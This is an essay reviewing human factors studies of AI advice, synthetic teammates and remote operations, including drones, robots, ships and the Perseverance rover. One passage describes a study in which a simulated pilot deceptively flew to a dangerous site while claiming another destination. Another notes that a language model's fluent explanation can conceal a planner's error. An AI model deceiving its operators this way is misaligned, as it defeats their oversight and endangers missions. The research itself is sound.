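More information does not always make people more careful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, a simulated agent that recommends route changes for a convoy of the participant's own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. In each experiment, 60 participants, mostly around 21 years old, each completed three missions of about half an hour.

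RoboLeader recommended six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. Participants had to accept or reject each recommendation while watching camera feeds for threats, reading messages from a commander and answering questions about the situation. They had enough information to make the right choice without RoboLeader. For example, the map might have a fog icon on the planned route, but the commander had sent a message that the fog had cleared.

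In the first experiment, one group of 20 people saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another 20 also saw a reason, such as dense fog. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how long ago the report had arrived, such as one hour.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | Plus reason | Plus reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
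| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Perception score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension score | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection score | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations when RoboLeader gave a reason. A likely explanation is that they knew what to check. Someone who read "dense fog" could compare it with the commander's latest message, without first having to work out which report was behind a bare "change recommended."

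Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think it created ambiguity, because an hour-old report of fog might no longer be accurate and the message gave no guidance. Participants then deferred to the agent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only whether the age appeared, so it cannot rule out others. For example, some participants may have taken a precise time as a sign that the software had already checked the report.

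The group that saw the age of the report also had the highest perception and projection scores. Its perception scores were higher than those of the group that saw only the reason by a statistically reliable margin, but the evidence on projection was weaker. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants were more aware of their surroundings partly because they neglected the route decisions. The longest message led people to accept more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the reason alone, yet it would have looked best in a study that measured only awareness.

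The group that used RoboLeader best also trusted it least. Some distrust was appropriate, because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. A company that chose a display by asking operators which one they trusted most would probably have picked one of the two worse displays.

### Information about the choice itself

In the first experiment, participants saw hazards on the current route but no information about the alternative route, although the experimenters had told them it was at least as safe. In the second, with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on both routes. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which listed each hazard and how much weight it carried.

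Giving reasons now made little difference. Participants accepted an average of 1.0 wrong recommendations without reasons, 0.9 with reasons, and 1.5 with reasons and the age of each report, and these differences could easily have arisen by chance. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, reports that access to the agent's reasoning did not improve situation awareness here either. Wright still concludes that the ambiguous information appeared to encourage complacency, but the wrong acceptances are only weak evidence of this.

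Among participants who saw no reasons, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.0 in the second, where participants could see the hazards on both routes. That is a bigger improvement than the reasons brought in the first experiment. However, the group in the second experiment made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, 13.2 out of 18 compared with 14.1. They must therefore have rejected nearly four of the twelve correct recommendations, whereas the comparable group in the first experiment rejected fewer than one. Seeing the hazards made participants more willing to overrule the software, whether it was right or wrong.

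The participants were different people, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. But it suggests that before designers explain a recommendation, they should check whether the operator can see the alternatives. In the drone example, a map of current winds over the bay and the shore might be more useful than a paragraph about why the software recommends the shore.

Participants in the second experiment took about 12.5 seconds to decide when shown reasons and 10.9 seconds without them, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation paused from the time they acknowledged a recommendation until they decided, so nothing else happened while they read. Remote operators don't get such a pause, and for those in Veitch's ship experiment who had 20 seconds to act, two extra seconds of reading would have taken a tenth of their time.

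### When people don't use the reasons

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found that stating the machine's reasoning made little difference to anything the researchers measured. In a simplified naval task, 128 participants recruited online each steered a ship among six others. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. All the ships moved at random about a quarter of the time, so participants had to watch for a pattern over many moves. In earlier experiments, people without help had correctly identified the hostile ship and its behaviour about half the time.

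A rule-based aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half of the participants also saw the reason on screen. The aid made people faster and more accurate, although they still fell short of the best possible performance, and showing the reason added little.

Patton and colleagues point out that people may not attend to explanations, particularly printed ones, when the task already takes up their attention. Participants had six ships to watch, and reading about one of them competed with that task. The reasons also concerned a ship's recent movements, which were no longer on the screen. To check such a reason, participants would have had to remember where the ship had been several moves earlier, which was already the difficult part of the task. A trail behind each ship might have helped more than a written sentence, because participants could have checked it at a glance.

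Letting people choose when to see the machine's reasons might help if the problem is that they ignore reasons they did not ask for. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 73 undergraduates each completed 150 missions. In each mission, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily each could be detected. A simulated recommender gave them advice that was right 80% of the time.

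The basic display showed how much weight the recommender gave to each factor. The fuller display also had a bar graph of the scores the recommender had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. In 50 of the missions, participants chose which display to see. In the other 100, the experimenters assigned each display half the time.

When they had the choice, participants across the two experiments asked for the fuller display in 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Higher stakes did not change how often they asked, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate. When the experimenters imposed the fuller display, participants made decisions faster, but their accuracy did not improve.

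When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their data with those from their earlier experiments on the same task, the fuller display did improve accuracy and reduce decision time and workload. The benefit may therefore be real but too small to appear in every experiment. The researchers also warn that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice, good or bad.

### How a good reason can hide an error

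An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in their task. Suppose fuel counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 40 units of fuel and vehicle 2 needs 45, but rain on vehicle 1's route raises its total to 50, so vehicle 2 is the better choice.

If the recommender leaves out the rain, its graph shows a bar of 40 for vehicle 1 and 45 for vehicle 2, with a green outline around the shorter bar. A participant who compares the graph with the map will notice that the rain symbol on the map is missing from the graph, but one who reads only the graph will see that 40 is less than 45 and accept the advice. The graph matches the advice because both come from the same faulty calculation. This participant has read the explanation instead of checking the advice, and the bad advice may seem better supported than it would without the graph.

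Reasons are therefore most useful when they direct people to evidence that the software did not produce. The short reason in the first RoboLeader experiment probably worked this way, since participants could compare it with the commander's messages. Such evidence can be scarce in remote operation. If the operator and the software rely on the same camera and it has missed the helicopter, comparing the explanation with the picture will not reveal the helicopter, but a second sensor or a call to somebody on site might.

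A language model's plausible explanation could hide such an error even better, because it need not be based on the calculation. In Tatasciore's experiments, the graph showed the recommender's actual calculation, so rain was visibly missing. If a route planner leaves out rain and a separate language model then justifies the route, the text may cover distance, fuel and arrival time so smoothly that the reader doesn't notice the omission.

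If the operator asks about the rain, the model's answer is much more useful when it comes from the planner's records than when the model only infers what a good planner would have done. Designers can reduce the risk of inferred answers by having the model link each reason to the reading behind it, show when that reading was taken, and clearly mark anything the planner did not use.

An experiment with planted errors could compare three ways of showing operators the planner's reasoning: its raw calculation, a written explanation, and a model they can question. The simulation should keep running while operators read, and researchers should score their awareness of the planner separately from their awareness of what is happening around the vehicle.

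## Experiments on teams with a machine member

In most of the experiments so far, one person worked alone with the software, so nobody had to pass information to a colleague. Since 1997, Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona has studied how crews pass information to each other, using a simulated drone that takes three people to operate. In the 2010s, the laboratory replaced the human pilot with software.

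### A drone that takes three people

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph a series of targets, usually 11 or 12. A navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. A pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. A photographer adjusts the camera and judges whether each photo is good enough. In the experiments described here, the crew communicated almost entirely by typed messages.

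*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best order for messages among a navigator, a pilot and a photographer. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer then tells the other two whether the photo is good.

The laboratory gives crews two main scores. The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls mostly when crews are slow to take good photos. Missed targets and time spent with a warning or alarm on also lower it. Target efficiency also starts at 1,000. It loses one point for every second the drone spends inside the target's radius and 200 points for a bad or missed photo.

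### Software in the pilot's seat

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and skill. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could fly the drone and exchange messages. It was not a language model. The other members had to write to it in full, unambiguous sentences, and were warned in their instructions that it would probably not recognise "H-area" misspelled as "haere".

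Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews, ten of each kind. All had students as navigator and photographer. The pilot was the software, another inexperienced student, or a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking and passing on information at the right moments. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, reported the comparison in a journal. The averages were:

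| | Software pilot | Student pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates offered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

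Crews with the software pilot matched the all-student crews on the mission score but handled targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert did best on both measures. They were also the only crews whose mission scores reliably improved with practice, perhaps because the expert's well-timed messages taught the other two crew members what to send and when.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot relied more on asking for information than on offering it. Judging by the counts, however, these crews seem to have both offered and asked for less. The expert's crews asked the most questions because the script called for them, so a question doesn't necessarily mean that somebody failed to anticipate a need. Asking the photographer for the right altitude two minutes before a target is good teamwork, but waiting to ask until the aircraft is above the target causes a delay.

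In 120 test runs with basic software agents in the other two seats, the software pilot averaged 889 on the pilot's score, well above the student pilots. With people in those seats, it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the student pilots' scores. Testing it without human teammates would therefore have given a misleading forecast of how it would perform with them.

The software pilot stopped interacting with its crew in four of its 50 missions, even when the crew wrote to it correctly. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for these missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for a study of how a working machine affects a team, but a remote operator would regard a pilot that stopped interacting as a serious failure. Scoring the four missions as zero would lower the average for crews with the software pilot from 293 to about 270,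 which is still no worse than the average for all-student crews.

### One target, step by step

Suppose the next target is H-area, and the photographer needs the drone above 3,000 feet to get a good picture. The navigator sends the pilot the target's name, speed limits and radius. In a well-coordinated crew, the photographer asks for that altitude while the drone is on its way, and the pilot climbs before arriving. If the photographer needs 20 seconds inside the radius to take the picture, target efficiency is 980.

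In a poorly coordinated crew, the drone arrives at 2,500 feet and nobody has mentioned altitude. The photographer asks how high it is, the pilot answers, and the photographer asks for more than 3,000 feet. In an earlier experiment with this task, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. At that rate, the three messages take about 32 seconds, not counting typing time. If the climb takes another 30 seconds and the picture 20, the drone spends 82 seconds inside the radius and the crew scores 918.

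The pilot could have saved 21 seconds by reporting the altitude on approach, because the photographer would not have needed to ask and wait for an answer. The photographer could have saved all 62 seconds by asking for the climb in advance. Losing 62 seconds at each of 12 targets would take up more than 12 minutes of a 40-minute mission.

The times for the climb and the picture are invented, but the size of the result is realistic. Crews with the software pilot scored 46 fewer points per target than the all-student crews. This could mean 46 extra seconds at each target, one more bad or missed photo in every four or five targets, or some of both.

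### Did the machine cause the difference?

People may coordinate differently with a teammate just because they think it is a machine. To test this, Cooke's laboratory ran an experiment with 20 crews in which every pilot was human, but half of the crews believed theirs was a computer. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported a preliminary impression that people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely.

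The complete data did not support this. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages and had almost identical mission scores, 256 for those who believed their pilot was a computer and 259 for the others. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports that those who believed their pilot was a computer liked the pilot more and gave it more suggestions, but planned less and were less efficient at the targets.

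Part of the lower efficiency with the real software pilot may therefore come from what people expect of a machine, and part from the writing rules, since all-student crews could type however they liked. Neither explanation accounts for the software's own behaviour. Demir and colleagues say it knew its own task and needs but understood very little about its colleagues' tasks, so it could not reliably detect when they needed something from it.

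### Awareness as an exchange of messages

Cooke's group developed a theory called interactive team cognition from this research. According to the theory, a team's thinking consists of its members' interactions, and these predict the team's performance better than each member's knowledge does. On this view, the ferry crew is aware of the cooling fault if the engineer's warning reaches the operator before the operator speeds up. A researcher would time the warning instead of stopping the simulation to question the engineer and the operator.

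The theory resembles Hutchins's account of navigation but adds measures that researchers can calculate from message logs. One is a coordination score based on when the navigator gives information, the pilot negotiates and the photographer gives feedback at each target. When the laboratory compared ten crews using text with ten using voice, the text crews had lower coordination scores and steadier timing. Cooke and colleagues caution that the text crews coordinated differently, not worse. Mission scores did not differ reliably between the two groups, although crews did better when they read messages sooner.

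Demir and colleagues used another measure, called determinism, which describes how predictable a crew's pattern of messages is. They divided each mission into one-minute windows and recorded which members sent a message in each. In simplified form, two minutes match if the same members wrote in both, and determinism is the share of matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence:

determinism = matches within repeated sequences / all matches

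Suppose one person writes each minute, in the order navigator, pilot, photographer, navigator, pilot, photographer. Minute 1 matches minute 4, 2 matches 5, and 3 matches 6. These matches form one repeated sequence, so determinism is 100%. Now suppose each member writes just as often, but in the order navigator, pilot, photographer, pilot, navigator, photographer. There are still three matches, but no two are part of the same sequence, so determinism is 0%.

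For one example crew of each kind, determinism was 52% with the software pilot, 34% with a student pilot and 47% with the expert pilot. Demir and colleagues concluded that the best crews are neither rigid nor erratic. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, which also analysed activity in the drone and its controls, likewise describes the crews with software pilots as rigid.

The evidence that a middle level of determinism is ideal is weak, although it makes sense that a crew should have a routine and be able to depart from it. The expert also flew better than the other pilots and followed a script for exchanging information, so the crews' success may have had little to do with their determinism. No fixed range of determinism separates good crews from bad ones. In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, the example of less predictable communication was an all-human crew with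 a determinism of 46%, almost the same as that of the expert's crew.

The calculation of determinism also leaves out the content of messages and counts silent minutes as matching each other. In the example crew with the software pilot, determinism tended to be high when all three members were silent, so a high value need not reflect a routine for passing on information.

Cooke's group measures team situation awareness more directly by introducing "roadblocks", such as an unexpected new target, and recording whether the crew overcomes them. Crews with the expert had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that all-student crews had, and about seven times the odds of crews with the software pilot. The difference between the all-student crews and the crews with the software pilot was not statistically significant.

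This measure suits a crew in which only one member needs to notice the problem and tell the right colleague. However, a crew can understand the problem and still fail because it runs out of time. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection about circular reasoning applies here, because overcoming a roadblock is itself a kind of performance. Freezing the mission to ask each member about the new target would help distinguish a crew that never knew about it from one that knew but responded too slowly.

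### Broken displays, lost messages and an attack

Timing measures may be less useful when delays are normal. In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, Cooke and colleagues disrupted communication between pairs of crew members to see how the crews would respond. The disruptions went largely unnoticed because people using text chat are used to waiting for replies, and the awareness results were not reported. A remote crew could likewise assume that a colleague is busy when the link has failed.

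In a later experiment, 20 crews flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Each crew had two students and an experimenter who imitated a software pilot with a limited vocabulary. Demir and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Automation failure:** the pilot or photographer lost information from a display, such as the distance to the target.
- **Autonomy failure:** the supposed software pilot misunderstood its colleagues or failed to anticipate what they needed.
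- **Cyberattack:** near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew to a dangerous site while claiming to be going elsewhere.

Over the ten missions, crews got better at handling automation failures but overcame fewer autonomy failures. They handled the attack poorly. Members also learned to offer more information and ask for less, so the decline in handling autonomy failures does not reflect a general loss of teamwork.

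A missing number on a display is fairly easy to notice, and a colleague may be able to supply it, but a misunderstanding may stay hidden until the drone does something wrong. The crews may also have grown used to the pilot and checked it less, as people do with reliable automation, but the experiment did not test this. The attack was harder still because the pilot's messages were false, so a crew had to compare them with the drone's actual path. The attack happened only once, in the busiest mission, so the results don't show how well crews would detect such deception under an ordinary workload.

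One low-scoring crew communicated a lot during an automation failure and resolved it, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure. A high-scoring crew communicated more during every failure and overcame them all. These are only two crews, but they suggest why an average message count is a poor measure of coordination. Both crews could send the same total over 40 minutes and still differ in how much they communicate during a critical two minutes.

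### Two operators with two robots

Remote crews also need to know what their human colleagues are doing. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) tested a shared display and a shared room as ways to help them. The October 2026 experiment did not test AI advice.

Eight pairs of students dealt with an emergency in a simulated nuclear plant. One person flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find a radiation source, turn a valve to shut it off, and carry a dummy to safety. Each pair did this under three conditions. In one, a shared display showed both operators the views from both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras. In another, the operators had separate displays, and each saw only their own robot's camera.

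| | Same room, shared display | Apart, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay at handoffs | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Correct answers when the simulation froze | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Self-rated mutual awareness | 5.96 | 5.46 | 3.53 |
| Self-rated sense of the partner's presence | 6.09 | 3.96 | 6.03 |
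| Self-rated workload | 38 | 58 | 42 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Mutual awareness, the sense of knowing what the partner was doing, depended mainly on the display. It fell sharply when partners in the same room could not see the other robot's camera view, but only slightly, and not reliably, when partners who shared that view were apart. The sense of presence depended on whether the partners were in the same room.

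Pairs with the shared display still finished faster, had fewer collisions and reported a lower workload when they were in the same room. They also answered more questions correctly, although their ratings of mutual awareness barely changed. Operators who are apart may therefore feel well informed about each other but know less about the situation.

The pairs that talked most performed worst. Talking probably didn't cause this, since people with separate displays had to describe what their partners could not see. They also used more words per minute, about 47 compared with 32 for pairs in the same room with a shared display, so the longer missions do not fully explain why they talked more.

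The experiment had no condition in which operators were apart and had separate displays, so it can't show how much a shared display helps people who are already apart. Remote operations centres need that comparison most. An aid that draws both operators' attention to the same hazard might also help them, but that would need a separate test.

Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026), in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*, had 18 pairs control three robots through a miniature map shown in a headset. Pairs coordinated better around one map in the same physical space than with separate private maps, even though the robot controls were the same. An operator could also temporarily reserve a robot, so that two people could not send it conflicting commands even if they lost track of what the other was doing.

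### Language models in human crews

A language model would not need the software pilot's writing rules, but it would still have to determine what its teammates need and when. No published experiment appears to have included a language model in a remote operations crew and measured the crew's situation awareness. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 examine parts of this problem, mostly in other kinds of work.

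Crews save time by agreeing on short names for things. After a few exchanges, "the rusted valve behind the second pump" may become "the rusty one". *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (January 2026) tested this kind of common ground with pairs in which one partner described things and the other identified them. Pairs of people became more efficient over time, but models that process images and text did not adapt flexibly to their human partners. Newer models may do better. The study also covers only names for objects, and a model that uses those well could still send its messages at the wrong time.

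People also change how much they communicate when a teammate is a machine, but not always in the same direction. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI member spoke less often and more briefly than all-human teams and performed worse, and it suggests that the reduced communication may have contributed. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people doing office work sent more messages to an AI partner than others did to a human partner. More of the messages were about the task and fewer were social.

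These results are compatible because an office worker has to write instructions to hand a task to an AI agent, while people sharing control of a moving machine may be able to respond to its movements without speaking. Sending more messages does not necessarily improve performance. Among the 20 all-human drone crews in the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, those that sent more messages tended to have lower mission scores, although the correlation of −0.34 is too weak to be reliable with so few crews.

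Only one of these experiments, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed teams for several weeks. It placed a language-model teammate in the group chats of 17 student teams, which met weekly to talk for about ten minutes. Software monitored the conversation and prompted the model to contribute at certain moments, such as when a member had gone quiet. In nine teams, the model challenged ideas the group had agreed on too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quieter members to speak and acknowledged contributions that others had overlooked.

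Students rated the supportive version less helpful throughout. However, teams working with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams rated theirs at the start, and higher by the end. Anyone choosing between the versions after a single session would have picked the wrong one if the aim was better collaboration over a term. This is a reason to test a new agent with a remote crew over many shifts, and to ask separately whether people like it and whether it helps them work together. However, the students were discussing course problems, and Nixon and colleagues measured how students felt about their collaboration, not whether each student had the facts they needed.

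*TRIBE* (2026) is closer to operational work. It uses only transcripts of team communication to predict performance in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each team consisted of an engineer, a medic and a transporter, with an AI adviser, a human adviser or none. The rescue data came from an earlier research programme. If such predictions proved reliable, a control centre could look for signs of trouble without interrupting its crews. However, because they predict only a score, they could miss problems in a crew that was heading for a good score for the wrong reasons.

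### What ten crews can show

The 70 students in the software-pilot experiment provided only 30 independent observations, one per crew, because members of a crew affect each other's results. With ten crews of each kind and the observed variation in scores, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 125 points or more in the mission score. It detected the expert's 149-point advantage over the student pilots.

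The groups were too small to show that the two kinds of crew performed equally well. Crews with the software pilot scored 44 points more than the all-student crews, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20 points worse to 110 points better. Although the difference was not significant, the crews with the software pilot could have had a substantial advantage or a small disadvantage. The evidence for lower target efficiency is stronger because each crew photographed many targets.

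Kenan and colleagues needed fewer participants because each pair tried every condition, which removes stable differences between pairs from the comparison. But eight pairs cannot be divided evenly among the six possible orders of three conditions, so practice may have affected the results. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the size of the significant effects they find. The direction of the large differences in handoff delay and mutual awareness is more believable than the exact figures.

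Student crews usually consist of strangers who have just learned the task. In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, training took an hour and a half. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) classifies the teams in several aviation and rescue studies as three-member teams assembled only for the study. Working crews have had months to learn what their colleagues need, so they may lose more than student crews do when software replaces a member. They may also notice sooner when the software has misinterpreted something. Student experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

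Experiments on teams can include more than ten groups. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed products alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This result is weak evidence about how a drone crew would perform, because two crew members may need to act at the same moment.

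A language-model pilot would make a larger drone experiment easier to run, because each crew would need only two people. Researchers could keep the flying software the same and change only whether the model offers information before anyone asks. If mission scores varied as much as in the earlier experiment, detecting a 50-point difference would take about 56 crews of each kind, or 224 participants. Pausing some missions to question both people would also show whether the extra messages improved their awareness or only their timing.

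## Field studies and interviews in working operations centres

People who have spent years in a wheelhouse or control room have many more working habits for new software to disturb than student crews in a laboratory do. Researchers study those habits by watching and interviewing people at their workplaces, and sometimes by asking them to try a prototype. They can discover things that experimenters would not think to vary, such as a smell that engineers use to recognise a fault. But these methods cannot measure how much an aid raises or lowers situation awareness, because researchers rarely have a comparable group without the aid and rarely test what people know while they work.

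Interviews also mix different kinds of evidence. An engineer may describe an alarm that went off last week, complain about alarms in general and predict what will go wrong in a remote centre that nobody has built yet. The description is evidence about current work, though memory may distort it, while the prediction mainly helps designers decide what to test. Much of the research on ships consists of predictions because many remote centres are still under development.

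### A second opinion on the bridge

Navigators who get advice from software have to judge its suggested manoeuvre as well as plan their own. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, asked 19 Swedish navigators to try such software in a simulator. Seven were final-year students, and the others included ship's officers, pilots and instructors. The simulator reproduced a ship's bridge, so the study concerns decision support on board rather than in a remote centre.

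The adviser was a prototype from the manufacturer Wärtsilä. It calculated how close other ships would come and, typically 20 to 24 minutes ahead, suggested changes of course or speed to keep them at least half a nautical mile away. A "play ahead" function showed on the chart how the traffic would develop if the navigator followed a suggestion. The navigator could ignore the suggestions.

Three navigators took part at a time, each on a separate bridge but in the same simulated traffic. They completed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with the adviser and some without. The researchers watched by video and then interviewed the three together for about an hour. The findings come mainly from these interviews.

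Navigators liked having the adviser confirm a plan they had already made. One called it a "buddy" and another compared it to a co-pilot. They quickly dismissed it as useless or even dangerous if it disagreed with them early in a scenario, but seemed more tolerant of later disagreements if it had agreed with them early on. Their trust therefore depended partly on when the adviser disagreed, which is a poor guide to whether it was right.

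Agreement between the adviser and the navigator is also weaker confirmation than it may feel, because both applied the international collision rules to much the same data. They agreed most of the time in these simple three-ship scenarios, so the scenarios provide little evidence about how navigators handle bad advice.

The navigators considered "play ahead" the adviser's most useful feature for safety. It supports projection, but it assumes that every other ship keeps its course and speed. A ship moving at 12 knots covers four nautical miles in 20 minutes. If it turns ten degrees just after the forecast is made, it ends up about 0.7 miles from its forecast position, more than the half-mile safety margin. The display could therefore improve a navigator's projection in steady traffic but worsen it when other ships manoeuvre.

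All the navigators agreed that the adviser lacked seamanship. They defined the word differently, but most meant an overview of the situation, including how their own actions would affect other ships. Some suggested that ships should share their planned routes so that the adviser would rely on fewer assumptions.

Researchers had already tested route sharing in a project that Aylward also worked on. Aylward and colleagues report that several of its services were useful but changed working practices in ways that could affect communication, workload and awareness. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) brings together research from 2017 to 2022 with 65 bridge officers and 16 operators who monitor ship traffic from shore. The research took place in Gothenburg and in Warsash, England, and used simulators, virtual reality, questionnaires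 and interviews. Operators expected decision support to affect their work, but not necessarily in the way its designers intended.

Some of the 19 navigators feared that the adviser would encourage complacency, though they attributed the risk mainly to "certain" other navigators who might take shortcuts. Nearly all wanted schools to keep teaching core navigation skills. They also said that many officers already do not understand all the functions of their electronic charts, and that training on existing equipment should come before new features.

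The group was probably more receptive than most seafarers. Before the trial, 15 of the 19 participants viewed technical decision support positively or very positively, and none viewed it negatively. The weather was perfect in every scenario. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that navigators in general would welcome the adviser, but their objections are more informative because they came from people inclined to like it.

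### Reviewing a route on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has used Anthropic's language model Claude in a working remote operation, to plan two routes for its Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove them on 8 and 10 December 2025. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the work was divided.

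| Task | Usual practice | December 2025 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Study the terrain from above | Human planners | Claude |
| Place waypoints and write the commands | Human planners | Claude, which then revised its own draft |
| Run the commands in a simulation | Engineers | Engineers |
| Check the route against images taken on the ground | Human planners, as they draw it | Human planners, after Claude had drawn it |
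| Steer around obstacles between waypoints | Software on the rover | Software on the rover |

For these two drives, the engineers' new job was to collect data and experience from years of driving and give it to Claude as context, instead of laying out the route point by point. They still had to decide whether the route was safe, but now they were judging a finished plan.

According to Anthropic, the engineers made minor changes to the route before sending it, so NASA JPL's description of it as created "without the input of human route planners" can be true only of the draft. Claude had worked from overhead images. The engineers also had images from the ground, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and they divided the route into finer steps there.

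The engineers might have accepted the original waypoints if they had had only the overhead images. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions, but any simulation can miss a hazard missing from its terrain model.

Reviewing a Mars drive is also easier than reviewing advice about a ship that is about to collide. A signal took about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so nobody could correct the drive once it had begun, but the engineers could examine the whole plan before sending it. An operator with only seconds to accept or reject a manoeuvre cannot check it as thoroughly.

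Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude this way would halve planning time, and lists shorter training as another benefit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and neither account compares how well engineers understand terrain after reviewing a route with how well they understand it after drawing one. Shorter training could also weaken the review. The engineers who adjusted the route knew what sand ripples can do to a rover, and people who only check finished routes may not learn this as well. Hutchins's navigators likewise learned to supervise a job by first doing it.

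The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had travelled by October 2026. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still describes planners on Earth as selecting the waypoints. The rover's own navigation software had evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance. The drives with Claude show that a language model can draft a usable route, but not how its long-term use would change the team.

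Scheduling had already changed in a similar way. Until October 2023, the team on Earth fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. Since then, software on the rover has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes, which has significantly reduced idle time, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). The change presumably also means that the team knows less precisely in advance when each activity will happen and has to reconstruct the actual sequence afterwards.

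### Sorting alarms from several ferries

A remote operator on shore may have to follow several ships at once and decide which one needs attention. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) examines how this might work on short Nordic routes. Man and Persson visited battery-powered and hybrid ferries, remote centres, a pilotage operator and a training academy. Their 44 participants included 27 people with navigation backgrounds and 17 engineers or technical experts. Both researchers work for ABB, which supplies technology for remote ship support.

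Their findings combine observations, participants' accounts of current work and expectations about future centres:

| Observed on site | Described by participants | Expected by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 screens at one workstation | Nearly half of all alarms on one hybrid ferry were false | Operators will confuse one ship's situation with another's |
| Inconsistent alarm displays and disconnected systems | A blackout on another ferry could set off hundreds of alarms at once | Long periods of monitoring will cause boredom and loss of skill |
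| A lost connection during a visit to a remote centre | Automation changed mode without warning during critical approaches | Delays of more than about a second may be unacceptable in urgent manoeuvres |

False alarms probably take up more time on shore than on board. Engineers told Man and Persson that they notice some developing faults by sound or smell before any alarm goes off. An engineer on the ferry can also walk over to a battery that has raised an alarm, while an operator on shore has to compare readings or call the crew. As a hypothetical example, if six ferries each raised four alarms an hour and each alarm took a minute to check, the operator would spend 24 minutes of every hour checking alarms. If half the alarms were false, 12 of those minutes would go to false alarms.

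Software that groups related alarms and puts the urgent ones first could save much of this time, and Man and Persson recommend it. But they did not test such software, so their study shows a need for it but not that it works. Operators would also need a way to see which alarms the software had moved down the list.

One company envisaged two navigators and one engineer supervising four to six ships. At another centre, when an operator was busy with a critical event on one ship, a backup operator temporarily monitored the rest of the fleet. Participants thought this arrangement could fail with more ships. The backup operator has to understand several ships at short notice, and a second emergency would leave nobody free to watch the others.

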